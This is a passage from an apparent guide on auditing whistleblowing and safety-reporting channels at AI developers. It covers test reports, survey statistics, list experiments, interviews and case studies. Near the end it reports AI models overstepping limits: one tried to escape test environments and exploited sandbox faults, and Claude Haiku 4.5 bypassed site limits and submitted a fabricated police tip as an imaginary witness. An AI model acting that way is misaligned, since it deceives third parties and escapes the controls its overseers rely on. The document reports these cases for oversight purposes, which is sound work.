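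Announcing the tests would make handlers more careful, so the auditor might see better work than usual. That seems acceptable, because staff benefit if handlers take every report seriously. Large numbers of fake reports are harder to justify, because the auditor can check delivery and triage with a few each year and study investigations through real cases.

### What US prosecutors ask

The Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) suggests the same approach. *Key Updates to the DOJs Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (Good, Dunn and Wykowska, 2024) describes it as guidance for prosecutors judging the compliance programme of a company facing criminal enforcement. The department first published the guidance in 2017 and updated it in September 2024.

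Prosecutors may ask whether a company periodically tests its hotline, "for example by tracking a report from start to finish". They may also ask whether it checks that employees know about the hotline and feel comfortable using it, and whether it measures how quickly it responds. The Department of Justice describes its questions as neither a checklist nor a formula. A company that never tests its hotline therefore breaks no rule, but it may struggle to convince prosecutors that the hotline works. The guidance concerns misconduct, so prosecutors may have no interest in a dangerous but lawful AI release.

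On 3 December 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) announced separate guidance on compliance at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, reports that the guidance creates no new legal obligations and requires no particular testing method. Prosecutors may give a company credit for detecting misconduct early enough to correct and report it, which gives developers some reason to want a channel that works. One official urged companies to welcome independent testing, though he seems to have meant tests of AI systems rather than reporting channels.

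### Tracing real cases

To trace real reports, the auditor starts with the complete list of cases in the company's system and picks some at random, then should add every case against an executive and every case closed within a day. Closed cases are the easiest to trace because they have an outcome, but the auditor should also check old cases that are still open, because a company could look efficient by never closing the difficult ones.

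For each case, the auditor reads the original report, not just the handler's summary, and writes down when the company received it, replied, classified it, assigned it, reached a decision and told the person who reported it what was decided. The auditor then checks the outcome against evidence outside the case file. If the file records that a team repeated a test, the auditor should ask for the new results.

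Soltes quotes a manager at ADT, a home security company, whose team found more than seven hotline calls, going back two years, that could have exposed a theft scheme. Nobody had properly investigated them. The scheme cost ADT more than $100,000, and the manager thought that investigating the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000. Test reports would have shown no problem with delivery, because the calls had all reached the company.

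The auditor should also compare the dates in the file with the date of the decision the report was meant to influence. A company can meet every deadline in its policy and still not confirm a fault like Mara's until after it has released the model.

Deadlines designed for other kinds of misconduct can be much too long for AI risks. A March 2026 Justice Department policy gives a company 120 days to disclose a crime after receiving an internal report of it. According to the National Law Review's *DOJ Issues New Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* (2026), a company that meets this deadline can avoid prosecution even if the whistleblower went to the department first. But 120 days is longer than the typical gap between a frontier developer's major releases.

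Tracing wastes little of the investigators' time and doesn't cast suspicion on anyone, but it lets another person read confidential reports. Someone who expected only the compliance team to read their file could reasonably object. The company should tell staff in advance that auditors may read cases. It can also remove names, although the details of a report like Mara's would still identify her. Its lawyers may withhold some files as privileged.

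An auditor who only traces existing cases will miss reports that never arrived, because an email that bounces doesn't create a case. The auditor therefore still needs to send a few test reports to check delivery.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose an auditor sends 20 test reports and the company handles all of them correctly. The true failure rate could still be about 14%.

If a channel fails at a rate *p*, the chance that *n* independent tests all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 95% confidence, the upper limit on *p* is the failure rate at which all the tests would succeed only 5% of the time. With 20 tests, (1 − *p*)^20 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 13.9%. If all 20 tests succeed, the auditor still can't rule out a lower failure rate, because it would produce that result more than 5% of the time.

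| Tests, all successful | Highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

With one failure in 20 tests, the limit rises to about 22%. A channel that ignored one report in ten, roughly the average in Soltes's study, would still pass all 20 tests 12% of the time.

The formula assumes that each test is independent, which is often untrue of delivery. A disconnected phone line fails every time, so a single call reveals it, and 19 more calls to a working line add almost nothing. The quality of triage varies with the subject and the person on duty, so repeated tests are more useful there. An auditor with 20 reports to send might use one or two on each route, repeat those every few months in case a link has broken, and use the rest to test different concerns and handlers. The results wouldn't justify a separate claim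 about each route, because even five successful tests of the phone line leave a failure rate of up to 45% plausible.

Lowering the limit to 5% would take 59 fake reports, more than twice the 28 real ones that a developer with 2,000 employees might receive in a year. The auditor could read all 28 real reports. The findings about how the company handled that year's reports would then have no sampling error, though the company might handle the next year's differently.

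## Surveying and interviewing staff

Auditors can't use test reports or case files to identify staff who saw a risk and never reported it. To find these people, auditors have to survey or interview staff, and those with the most to tell often have the most reason to keep quiet.

Staff who hide their concerns from a survey can make a bad company look good. Suppose 60 of the 200 staff at one developer withheld a safety concern in the past year, and half of them admit it in a survey. The survey counts 30 people, or 15% of staff. At a second developer, 100 of the 200 staff withheld a concern, but they are so frightened that only a fifth admit it. The survey counts 20 people, or 10%, so the second company seems healthier.

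An auditor can reduce this problem by making honest answers safer to give and by asking questions that take less courage to answer, though no survey avoids it completely.

### Who runs the survey and who receives it

An outside body should run the survey, keep the raw answers and write the summary. If human resources (HR) sends the form, staff will reasonably assume HR can read the replies. Opening the link on a work laptop may leave a record the employer can see, so the invitation should encourage people to use their own phones.

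The auditor has to choose between a confidential survey and an anonymous one. In a confidential survey, the auditor knows who gave each answer and promises not to tell. In an anonymous survey, the auditor doesn't know, so no court order or hacker can obtain the names. Anonymity makes it harder to stop someone from answering twice, but the auditor can hand out single-use codes at random without recording who received which. The auditor then has to send reminders to everyone, including people who have already replied.

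A staff directory is a poor list to sample from because it omits contractors and former staff. The auditor should ask for suppliers' lists and a list of every account with access to the models or the test results. The company could still leave people out. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) faced a similar problem in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which studies how governments could check each other's compliance with AI rules. They suggest comparing the people a developer puts forward with publications and social media, and checking that each person has the knowledge their job requires.

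A simple random sample can include too few of the people who matter most. If a developer has 1,500 staff, 60 of whom evaluate models for dangerous abilities, a random sample of 200 would include about eight evaluators. Inviting all 60 and sampling from the rest would be better. The auditor must then give each evaluator's answers less weight when estimating company-wide figures.

Contractors should get their invitations directly, because a supplier that passes on the survey may also tell its workers what to say. People who left in the past year are worth including too, since the most afraid or frustrated staff may already have gone. They have less to lose by being honest, although some have a grievance and others may have signed agreements that restrict what they can say. The auditor should report their answers separately from those of current staff.

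### Asking about the last concern

Questions about staff's recent behaviour give better evidence than questions about their attitudes. Many surveys ask whether staff agree that their company encourages them to speak up, but someone can agree and still have kept quiet about a concern last month. An auditor may also want to ask whether staff feel comfortable raising concerns, because the EU's Code of Practice treats that comfort as a sign of a healthy culture.

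The first question can be, "In the past 12 months, did you notice a faulty test, a security weakness or a breach of our safety framework that you thought someone should look into?" The examples help people who wouldn't have described their problem as a safety concern. Anyone who says yes then answers, "Think of the most recent one. What did you do?" The choices should include telling a colleague and telling a manager, or auditors will count people who raised the problem in ordinary conversation as having stayed silent.

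Asking people why they didn't report something invites excuses such as lack of time. It is less accusing to ask what would have changed their decision. The table has a question of this kind for each of four deterrents. The last column is for a separate test, in which staff respond to an imaginary case.

| Deterrent | Question about the most recent unreported concern | Sentence to add to the imaginary case |
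|---|---|---|
| Fear | Would you have reported it if nobody could find out it was you? | An outside firm will remove your name and anything that identifies you. |
| Futility | Did you expect anyone to act on a report? What happened the last time you or a colleague made one? | The company must repeat the test before the release if anyone reports a fault. |
| Lack of time | How long did you think a report would take? Would you have made one if someone else had written it up? | You can report by phone in two minutes, and someone else will write it up. |
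| Ignorance | Did you think the company's rules covered it? Where would you have sent a report? | The reporting policy lists this fault as an example and links to the form. |

The imaginary case could be Mara's: "You find that a safety test counted the model's refusals as wrong answers. Your manager approved the test, and the release is in five days. Would you file a report?" Some staff see only this text, and others also see one of the extra sentences. If 40% say yes to the plain version and 70% say yes when told that an outside firm will remove their name, then fear or embarrassment in front of colleagues is probably a large part of what deters staff from reporting. Nobody has to admit being afraid, because the evidence comes from comparing the groups.

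The comparison needs a lot of people. Dividing 200 staff among all five versions gives 40 answers per version, so a difference of less than about 22 percentage points between two versions could easily be chance. Testing only one extra sentence, with 100 people in each group, lowers that threshold to about 14 points. A small developer would do better to test only the deterrent it suspects most.

### The Deepwater Horizon survey

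People may also find it easier to describe their colleagues' fear than their own. A survey of workers on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig seems to show this. It was finished five weeks before the rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 people.

Transocean, which owned the rig, commissioned a review of its safety culture after four fatal incidents. Two inspectors from Lloyd's Register were on board from 12 to 16 March and spoke with at least 40 workers in focus groups and one-on-one interviews, according to a summary by the law firm Parker Waichman. The wider review covered hundreds of employees on four rigs and onshore.

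The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) reports that almost everyone on the Deepwater Horizon rig felt able to raise safety concerns, and felt that someone would act on them if the problem could be fixed on the rig. But the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling reported in *Changing Business as Usual* that 46% of the crew members surveyed thought some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. The reviewers still rated the rig "relatively strong" in many core aspects of safety management.

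These answers don't necessarily conflict. If everybody knew one frightened worker, the whole crew could have said that some people feared reprisals, so the 46% isn't an estimate of how many were afraid. But the question let people mention fear without admitting that they were afraid themselves. An auditor should ask both questions and look into any large gap between the answers.

The crew also felt that they had little influence over decisions made above rig level. Staff at an AI developer may likewise be willing to ask a teammate to repeat a test but not to challenge a launch date. A single question about "raising concerns" would hide this difference, so auditors should ask separately about problems a team can fix and decisions that executives make.

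The survey covered only Transocean's crew, but 47 of the 126 people on board on the day of the explosion worked for other companies. Even honest staff can be wrong about how safe their workplace is. Those who took part seem to have judged safety largely by how many injuries cost someone time at work, which the U.S. Chemical Safety Board points out reveals little about the risk of a major accident. Crew members also called the company's process for planning risky work sound, although investigators later found that it had not been properly carried out on this well.

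The summary report is dated 2 July 2010, ten weeks after the explosion. An auditor who hears about widespread fear in the first week shouldn't wait until the final report to disclose it, although neither investigation shows that someone withheld a warning that could have prevented the disaster. The offshore safety regulator later published a policy statement that listed freedom to raise concerns without retaliation as a mark of a strong safety culture. The Chemical Safety Board suggested that the regulator could also require companies to formally assess their cultures.

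### Small groups and missing answers

Publishing results for a small team can reveal how individuals answered. A common safeguard is a minimum group size, for example publishing nothing about a group with fewer than ten replies. This doesn't always work, because readers can sometimes work out a withheld group's results by subtracting the other groups' results from the total.

Suppose the company learns that six of the 12 people in Mara's department said they were afraid to report, including three of the nine engineers. It can then work out that the other three people, the evaluators, all said they were afraid. Before releasing any results, the auditor should check whether any combination of them would reveal individual answers. Even a large group's results can do this if everyone gives the same answer. If all 15 people in a team say they distrust their manager, the manager knows what each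 of them said.

Written comments are more likely than numerical answers to reveal who gave them. If an evaluator mentions 80 refusals, that detail may be nearly enough to identify them, so the auditor should paraphrase comments or combine several before the company sees them.

People who don't reply also affect the results. Suppose the auditor invites 200 people, 120 reply, and 12 of those admit to withholding a concern. The reported rate is 10%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 6% (12 of 200), if none of the other 80 withheld a concern, to 46% (92 of 200), if all of them did. This range assumes that the people who replied told the truth.

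The extremes are unlikely, but the auditor should publish them beside the 10%. Comparing response rates across teams also helps. A low rate in one team might mean its members are afraid, or only that they have a launch that week. The auditor could extend the deadline until after the launch, then telephone a few randomly chosen members and ask whether they saw the survey and felt safe answering it.

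### The list experiment

A list experiment estimates how many people have done something without asking any of them to admit it. It works like this:

1. The auditor splits the staff at random into two groups of equal size.
2. People in the first group see three harmless statements, such as "I had coffee this morning", "I have lived in more than one country" and "I have a pet". They give only the number that are true of them, not which ones.
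3. People in the second group see the same three statements and a fourth, "I withheld a safety concern". They also give only the number.
4. The auditor subtracts the first group's average from the second group's.

Suppose each group has 100 people, and the first group counts an average of 1.8 true statements and the second 2.1. The totals are then 180 and 210. Because the split was random, the harmless statements should account for about 180 in both groups. The other 30 must come from the fourth statement, which each person can count only once, so about 30% of staff withheld a concern.

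Someone in the second group who answers "two" reveals almost nothing, because any two of the four statements could be true. But someone who answers "four" reveals that all of them are true, including the sensitive one. The harmless statements should therefore include one that is true of very few people, and none that a manager could easily check.

The price of this protection is a much less precise result. If the answers in each group have a standard deviation of 0.9, the 95% interval for the difference is

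0.3 ± 1.96 × √(0.9²/100 + 0.9²/100) = 0.3 ± 0.25,

or from about 5% to 55%. The auditor can say that some people at this company are keeping quiet, but not whether they are a small minority or more than half the staff. The next table gives the interval for other group sizes if the estimate is still 30%.

| People in each group | Margin of error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±79 points | 0–100% |
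| 25 | ±50 points | 0–80% |
| 100 | ±25 points | 5–55% |
| 400 | ±12 points | 18–42% |
| 625 | ±10 points | 20–40% |

The experiment is useless for a team of 20. Surveying every member doesn't help, because the random split could put more coffee drinkers in one group than in the other. Even a company with 200 staff couldn't use the experiment to compare departments. If the company repeated it a year later, the estimate would have to change by about 35 points before the auditor could be confident of any improvement.

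Choosing harmless statements that are rarely true of the same person would help a little, because people's totals would then differ less. If this cut the standard deviation to 0.6, the interval for 200 people would narrow to 13–47%.

Asking the same 200 people directly would give a margin of error of only about six points, but the estimate would be too low because some people would be afraid to admit they had stayed silent. On average, the list experiment is more accurate only if fear lowers the direct estimate by more than about 12 percentage points. That may happen at a company that has just dismissed some of its critics. Where staff have little to fear, the direct question is probably better.

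The experiment also doesn't explain why people kept quiet. The 30% is a share of all staff, including those who never saw a problem, so if 60% had noticed something worth reporting, half of them would have withheld it. An auditor could use the same survey to ask staff whether they had noticed a problem, which is much easier to admit than withholding one.

### AIWI's survey of frontier developers

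AIWI's 2026 survey is open to employees of six developers. Its questions include how companies evaluate concerns and which reporting channels people know about. The core questions take five minutes and an optional second part takes ten. AIWI promises not to record IP addresses or use cookies, and stores any contact details separately from the answers. It advises people to respond from a personal device on a private network. Coventry University's ethics board approved the survey.

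Anyone with the link could pretend to work at OpenAI, so AIWI needs ways to detect impostors without identifying real employees. Besides asking insider trivia questions, it considers how each person was recruited, looks for odd patterns in how they move through the form, and later removes contradictory answers. These checks could catch careless impostors, but a former employee or a well-informed rival might pass them. They also seem to conflict with the promise of "no metadata collection", because AIWI says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. This may mean only timings and page order, but employees worried about being identified would want to know exactly what is monitored.

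AIWI doesn't plan to compare or rank the companies, which gives staff less reason to exaggerate or to protect their employer, but also means the results won't help an auditor choose between developers. Because respondents volunteer, even a thousand replies couldn't show what share of staff are afraid. The survey could still reveal deterrents that nobody had thought to ask about. AIWI intends to publish a report but doesn't appear to have released any results yet.

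### Interviews

In an interview, the auditor can ask follow-up questions, which is hard to do in a survey. But at least one person will know who the employee is, so the auditor needs to plan the meeting carefully.

The auditor, not the company, should choose whom to interview and should draw most of the names at random. Random selection gives a fair picture of the company but can easily miss a problem that few people know about. If 300 people work at Mara's company and the auditor picks 20, the chance of choosing at least one of the three people who opened her transcripts is 19%. The auditor should therefore also interview everyone in a few important teams, such as the evaluation team. This also protects Mara, because being interviewed doesn't single her out.

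Managers and company lawyers should not be present at interviews. A company lawyer represents the company, so an employee who describes retaliation in front of one alerts the company to the complaint. Employees should be free to bring their own lawyer. The company has a legitimate interest in protecting its trade secrets, and Baker and colleagues propose that both sides agree in advance on what the interviewers may ask. Staff could then tell the company if an interviewer pressed them for secrets. Agreeing on topics instead of exact questions would keep most of this benefit and make answers harder to rehearse.

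An unusually long interview can expose someone who had a lot to say. If most people come out after 15 minutes and Mara comes out after an hour, her manager can guess why. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that all employees make equally long visits to the verifier, the body checking the company, so that a person with something to disclose looks like everyone else. The visits would take place in a building the verifier controls, perhaps near the developer's offices, and the company would have to send relevant staff regularly.

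The proposal was meant for treaties between rival governments, but an auditor could use most of it. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 named 287 contributors. One interviewer would need about 144 hours, or roughly four weeks, for half-hour visits from all of them. Google DeepMind named 1,254 contributors for Gemini, and their visits would take more than four times as long. For very large companies, Baker and colleagues would limit the visits mainly to the most relevant staff. They acknowledge that interviews may fail if a company confines a violation to a few loyal people.

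When an employee has nothing to disclose and 20 minutes remain, the interviewer can ask how the team's tests work, or show the employee a few of the company's claims and ask whether they are right. Employees who wouldn't volunteer a complaint might still point out that a number in one of those claims is wrong.

It helps to begin with open questions about ordinary work. An interviewer might ask Mara, "When did a test result last surprise you, and what did you do about it?" Later questions can be more direct, such as "Have you ever decided not to report something?" A useful last question is what the auditor should ask her colleagues, because it lets her point to a problem without describing it.

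The auditor can still reveal Mara as the source after the interview. If she mentions the refusals on Monday and the auditor requests the transcripts of that test on Tuesday, her manager will guess who talked. It would be much harder to guess if the auditor interviewed the whole team first and then requested the transcripts of ten tests. The interviewer should also keep notes without names, on equipment the company can't access, and let people check any quotation from them before it appears in the report.

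### The interviews at Boeing

The largest recent exercise of this kind was at Boeing. After two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft, Congress ordered an expert review of the company's safety culture. The 24-member panel described its work in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, published in February 2024. Over 11 weeks, it held more than 250 interviews of at least an hour each with Boeing and FAA staff. The Boeing interviewees ranged from production workers to a board member. The panel also analysed seven surveys by Boeing and two unions, and read more than 4,000 pages of company documents.

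The interviews revealed several deterrents. Some employees hesitated to report safety concerns because the manager who investigated a report might also decide their pay and promotion. Employees were unsure which reporting system to use, and they doubted that Speak Up, the company's main internal portal, was anonymous. They preferred to tell their managers, but the panel couldn't confirm that anyone recorded or resolved those concerns systematically. People who filed reports didn't always learn the outcome.

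Boeing also employs more than 1,000 people who approve designs and carry out inspections on the FAA's behalf. Like an AI developer's evaluators, they check their own employer's products. Boeing had reorganised their management to protect them. The panel thought this had helped, but found that retaliation was still possible, particularly through pay and the ranking that decides who is furloughed. Some of these employees said their managers had treated them differently or changed their assignments.

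An auditor could improve on the panel's method. Boeing arranged the logistics of the interviews, and some interviewees said its legal department had briefed them beforehand. The panel didn't report what the lawyers said, which could have been harmless advice about confidentiality. Some panel members felt that employees treated the exercise as an audit, not a chance to collaborate. The panel also developed its criteria for judging the answers only after the interviews. It mostly used words like "some" and "many" to describe how common a view was, though with 250 interviews it could have given numbers.

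The panel made 53 recommendations, including an investigation process independent enough for staff to trust and timely feedback to people who report. It asked Boeing for an action plan within six months. In September 2024, the FAA agreed with all 53 and was tracking their completion, according to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). In April 2024, the panel had told the Senate that employees feared retaliation and doubted that their suggestions would lead to changes, according to Rosenblatt's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts*.

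### Nuclear inspectors at Watts Bar

Every two years, as part of a routine inspection, US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspectors ask some workers whether they feel free to speak up, according to the NRC's *Safety-Conscious Work Environment Issue of Concern Followup* (2011). The document sets out how inspectors should follow up a problem.

When inspectors assess a plant's safety culture in more depth, NRC guidance calls for two separate focus groups in each area of work. If there are too few people, inspectors can combine areas or hold individual interviews. They can interview control room operators, who can't easily leave their posts, one or two at a time. Another NRC procedure requires inspectors to complete training in running focus groups before they use them. Focus groups reach more people per hour than interviews do, and one person's story may remind others of their own. But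 everyone in the room hears who said what, so focus groups are a poor way to ask people about their managers.

In late 2015, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began a review of the Watts Bar nuclear plant in Tennessee after receiving allegations and inspection findings. After interviewing staff, it told the plant's owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), that the operations department had a "chilled work environment" (*Chilled Work Environment for Raising and Addressing Safety Concerns*, 2016). According to a follow-up NRC report (2017), workers there feared retaliation and felt that nobody was dealing with their concerns.

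TVA's *Response to NRC Letter Concerning a Chilled Work Environment* referred to a "perception" that operators weren't free to raise concerns. Such a perception can deter reporting even where no one has retaliated, because workers have to decide whether to report based on what they believe will happen.

In the summer of 2016, inspectors at the Watts Bar nuclear plant met 136 workers in 17 focus groups and found that the problems extended beyond the operations department, where the complaints had begun. In a survey that year, only 36% of maintenance workers said they felt free to report problems, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Watts Bar Lacks a Proper Safety Culture*. An auditor who had questioned only operations staff would have missed the problems in other departments.

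The same article quotes a finding that TVA's own employee concerns programme had written the executive summary of an investigation report, although independent investigators had done the work. Many executives read only the summary, so an auditor should write it and send it directly to the board.

Unlike an auditor invited by a developer, the regulator could compel changes. After mediation in June 2017, it issued an order in which TVA agreed to a long list of corrective actions, according to the Southeast Compact Commission's *Public Meeting Held re Safety Concerns at Watts Bar Nuclear Power Plant*. TVA was still reporting on its progress in October 2018, 31 months after the first letter, and a frontier developer could make about eight major releases in that time.

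## Using company records to find missing reports, retaliation and time pressure

An auditor with deep access can use test logs and performance reviews to look for risks that nobody reported and for harm to people who did report. These records help when staff hide their fear from an interviewer, because the dates on them are hard to change. The number of reports is easy to misread, even though it is the obvious place to start.

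### Why more reports can be a good sign

In the early 1990s, Amy Edmondson joined a Harvard team studying medication errors in hospitals. Across eight units, detected error rates were higher where staff rated their nurse manager and their unit more highly, according to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of her 1996 paper. She had expected units with good leadership and teamwork to make fewer errors.

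Edmondson first checked whether the better units had sicker patients, but adjusting for how ill patients were made the link slightly stronger. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor her theory, then spent a couple of days in each unit and rated how willingly staff talked about mistakes. His ratings supported her suspicion that the well-led units were reporting more of their errors rather than making more. In the two units with the most reported mistakes, nurses said it was normal to document mistakes, according to CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior*. In a more punitive unit, a nurse who had made an error recalled being "made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad", according to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*.

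Eight units is a very small sample, and the result is a correlation. The second researcher's visits make Edmondson's explanation more convincing, but nobody knows how many errors went unreported in the quiet units, so the study can't show that the open units were safer. It still gives auditors a reason to look at each team separately, because units differed even within the same hospital, and a company-wide total could hide a team that never reports anything.

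*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports later faced fewer and smaller government fines and major lawsuits. *The Value of Whistleblowing and Hotline Reporting* (Welch, 2020), an article for security managers, put the difference at 6.9% fewer pending major lawsuits over the next three years and 20.4% less paid in settlements.

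Welch reads a busy hotline as a sign that staff trust their company to act. This is plausible, but good managers might encourage reports and also avoid lawsuits for unrelated reasons. Stubben and Welch adjusted for related differences between companies, but management quality is hard to measure. A company might also use its hotline to settle disputes before anyone sues, which would reduce lawsuits without reducing problems. The data came from the hotline operator NAVEX, and 55% of the reports concerned personnel matters, so the study offers little evidence about whether reports of faulty safety tests prevent accidents.

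To interpret any count of reports, high or low, an auditor needs some idea of how many problems there were to report.

### How hospital inspectors found unreported harm

Hospitals can estimate how many harmful events go unreported by using a chart review. Reviewers read patients' medical records for signs of harm, such as a drug that doctors give only to reverse an overdose, and then check whether the hospital's own systems had picked up the same event. An organisation's capture rate is the share of known events that had been reported through its own channels.

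The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) has twice checked for missing reports of harm to patients on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people. Its 2012 report *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* estimated that these systems had captured only 14% of harm events.

The second study began with a review of 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* (2022) used this review to estimate that a quarter of Medicare patients had suffered harm during their stay. The reviewers had found 299 harm events, and in 2023 hospitals answered questions about 266 of them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. The hospitals had captured 94 of these events (35%) and missed 49%. The answers about the other 16%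 were unclear, so the capture rate was between 35% and 51%.

The large rise from 14% may not mean that staff had become more willing to report, because the second study counted more than incident reports. Hospitals most often found the 94 events by reviewing medical records (54%) or monitoring patients in real time (40%).

Fear may explain only a small part of what the hospitals missed. Staff considered 46% of the missed events to be known complications or side effects rather than harm, and said another 20% were hard to distinguish from the patient's illness, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. Several hospitals required a report only for serious injury or death. Staff said only 8% of the missed events should have been captured. The hospitals gave these explanations themselves, and calling a mistake a "known complication" could help them avoid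 blame. Even so, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* mainly recommends agreeing on what counts as harm.

Hospitals had investigated only 17 of the 48 captured events with enough information to judge, and had made improvements after 11. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that government rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 events to the authorities, but they had reported only five. An auditor in California could make the same check by comparing a developer's internal log with the critical safety incidents it has reported to the state.

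### Looking for unreported events at an AI developer

An auditor can adapt the chart review by using technical records in place of medical ones:

1. Choose a period and a set of systems, and write down what counts as an event. Examples are a test that ran in the wrong conditions, a model that reached a system it shouldn't have, and a safeguard that somebody left switched off.
2. Collect possible events from monitoring alerts, evaluation logs and the chat channels where engineers discuss incidents.
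3. Ask two reviewers to decide separately which ones are real events, without telling them whether anyone filed a report.
4. Search the company's log of reports for each event, using its date, the system involved and the description.
5. For each event missing from the log, find out who had opened the alert or the transcript.

Before the search, the auditor must decide whether a message in an incident channel counts as a report. An engineer who posts "the sandbox has internet access again" has told colleagues about the problem, even if the compliance team never hears of it. The simplest solution is to publish two capture rates, one that counts such messages and one that doesn't.

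It makes more sense for an auditor to start with transcripts that automated monitors have flagged than with a random sample, which would contain almost no incidents. Anthropic had to scan 481 million transcripts to find four. In 2026, Anthropic introduced a monitor that blocks a model's action and alerts a human when the model aggressively tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. If the company keeps these alerts, an auditor can pick 50 and check what the person who received each one did next.

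Anthropic also scanned recent transcripts and found various faults in how it had set up its sandboxes, the sealed environments in which it runs tests. Models had used these faults but had not compromised any outside system. An auditor would treat them as near misses and ask whether an engineer had noticed and reported any of them before the scan.

### Estimating how many events there were

Suppose auditors find 60 events in a company's technical records over six months. The company's own log contains 40 events from the same period, including 15 of the auditors' 60. The log's capture rate is 15 out of 60, or 25%. Because 60 is a small sample, the 95% interval is wide, from about 16% to 37%.

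The same numbers give an estimate of the total, by a method that ecologists use to count fish in a lake. If the log contains a quarter of the events that the auditors found, it probably contains about a quarter of all events. It has 40 entries, so the total would be

60 × 40 / 15 = 160.

The auditors' findings and the log together contain only 85 different events (60 + 40 − 15), which leaves about 75 that appear in neither. The estimated total would be roughly 110 at the high end of the capture rate's interval and 250 at the low end.

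The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- **Both sources cover the same events.** If the log includes product teams whose records the auditors never searched, the two lists don't describe the same group of events.
- **The auditors match events correctly.** If they recognised only 10 of the 15 shared events because the descriptions differed, they would estimate a total of 240.
- **Everything in the log is a real event.** If 10 of the 25 reports that the auditors couldn't match were false alarms, the total would fall to 120.
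- **Staff are as likely to report the events that auditors can find as the ones they can't.** This is the assumption most likely to be wrong.

Staff are more likely to notice an event, and so to report it, when it triggers an alert. Events with the clearest technical traces are therefore likely to appear in both sources. This makes the overlap larger than it would be by chance, so the estimated total is too low.

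Events that leave no trace affect the estimate more. Suppose the true figure for events that show up in technical records is 160, but there were another 100 that no system recorded and nobody reported, such as a manager telling an evaluator in a corridor to drop a difficult test. Those 100 events would not change the 60, the 40 or the 15, so the auditors would still estimate 160. The true total would be 260, and the company's log would contain 15% of it.

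The estimated total can also be too high. If engineers assume that someone else is dealing with every alert, they may report only the problems that monitors miss, which would make the overlap too small. The auditor can ask engineers whether they do this, but should still publish 160 as a rough figure and name the kinds of event it leaves out.

Staff may fail to report an event because they never saw it. Suppose they reported 15 of 60 events, or 25%, and access records show that somebody opened the alert or transcript for only 20 of the 45 unreported events. Staff then reported 15 of the 35 events that a person could have noticed, or 43%. That is a better measure of their willingness to report than 25%, although someone who opens a long transcript may still miss the problem in it.

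### The false police tip

A mistake by one of Anthropic's models shows why the auditor needs to know when somebody first saw an event. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it submitted a tip form as an imaginary witness who recalled seeing someone "matching the description". The page hadn't described a suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the police found the tip in their records only after Anthropic told them about it, and confirmed that it had gone to spam.

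The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* gives the dates on which Anthropic discovered the tip and told the police:

| Delay | Dates | Length | Records that could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the tip to its discovery | 18 July to 28 September | 72 days | Monitoring alerts, and a list of who opened the transcript |
| From its discovery to telling the police | 28 September to 7 October | 9 days | Internal messages, technical checks, the decision to notify |

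The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Nearly all of that time passed before Anthropic discovered the tip, and the public accounts don't mention anyone seeing the transcript earlier. If nobody had, the problem went undetected, and a better hotline or stronger protection from retaliation would have made no difference. But the delay was partly a failure to report if an employee read the transcript in August and didn't tell anyone.

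Someone who did read it and checked for broken rules could easily have decided there was nothing to report. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but hadn't ruled out submitting forms.

The nine-day delay is different because the company already knew about the tip. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* reports that Anthropic finished its technical checks before notifying the police, which is a reasonable order. An auditor would still want to know when the person who found the tip told a manager, and how long the company then took to decide to contact the police. Slow notification is now riskier for developers. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* reports that US officials said on 9 October that they were requiring AI companies to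 notify affected parties.

Members of Congress tried to separate detection from reporting when they asked about Anthropic's earlier hacking incidents. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, they asked whether anyone at Anthropic or its testing partner, Irregular, had noticed odd activity before the company's review began on 23 July. They also asked whether anyone had collected the network logs and who was responsible for reading them. They were asking a second time because Anthropic's reply to their first letter hadn't addressed the question. If nobody had the job of reading the logs, the company should assign it to someone, but if an engineer saw strange traffic and kept quiet, it needs to find out why.

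Better detection can lower a capture rate even when staff behave exactly as before. If a developer installed new monitors that revealed another 40 events no employee had seen, the capture rate in the earlier example would fall from 25% to 15% (15 out of 100). An auditor who compares one year with the next should therefore also calculate the rate for only the types of event that the old monitors could find.

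### What happened to the people who reported

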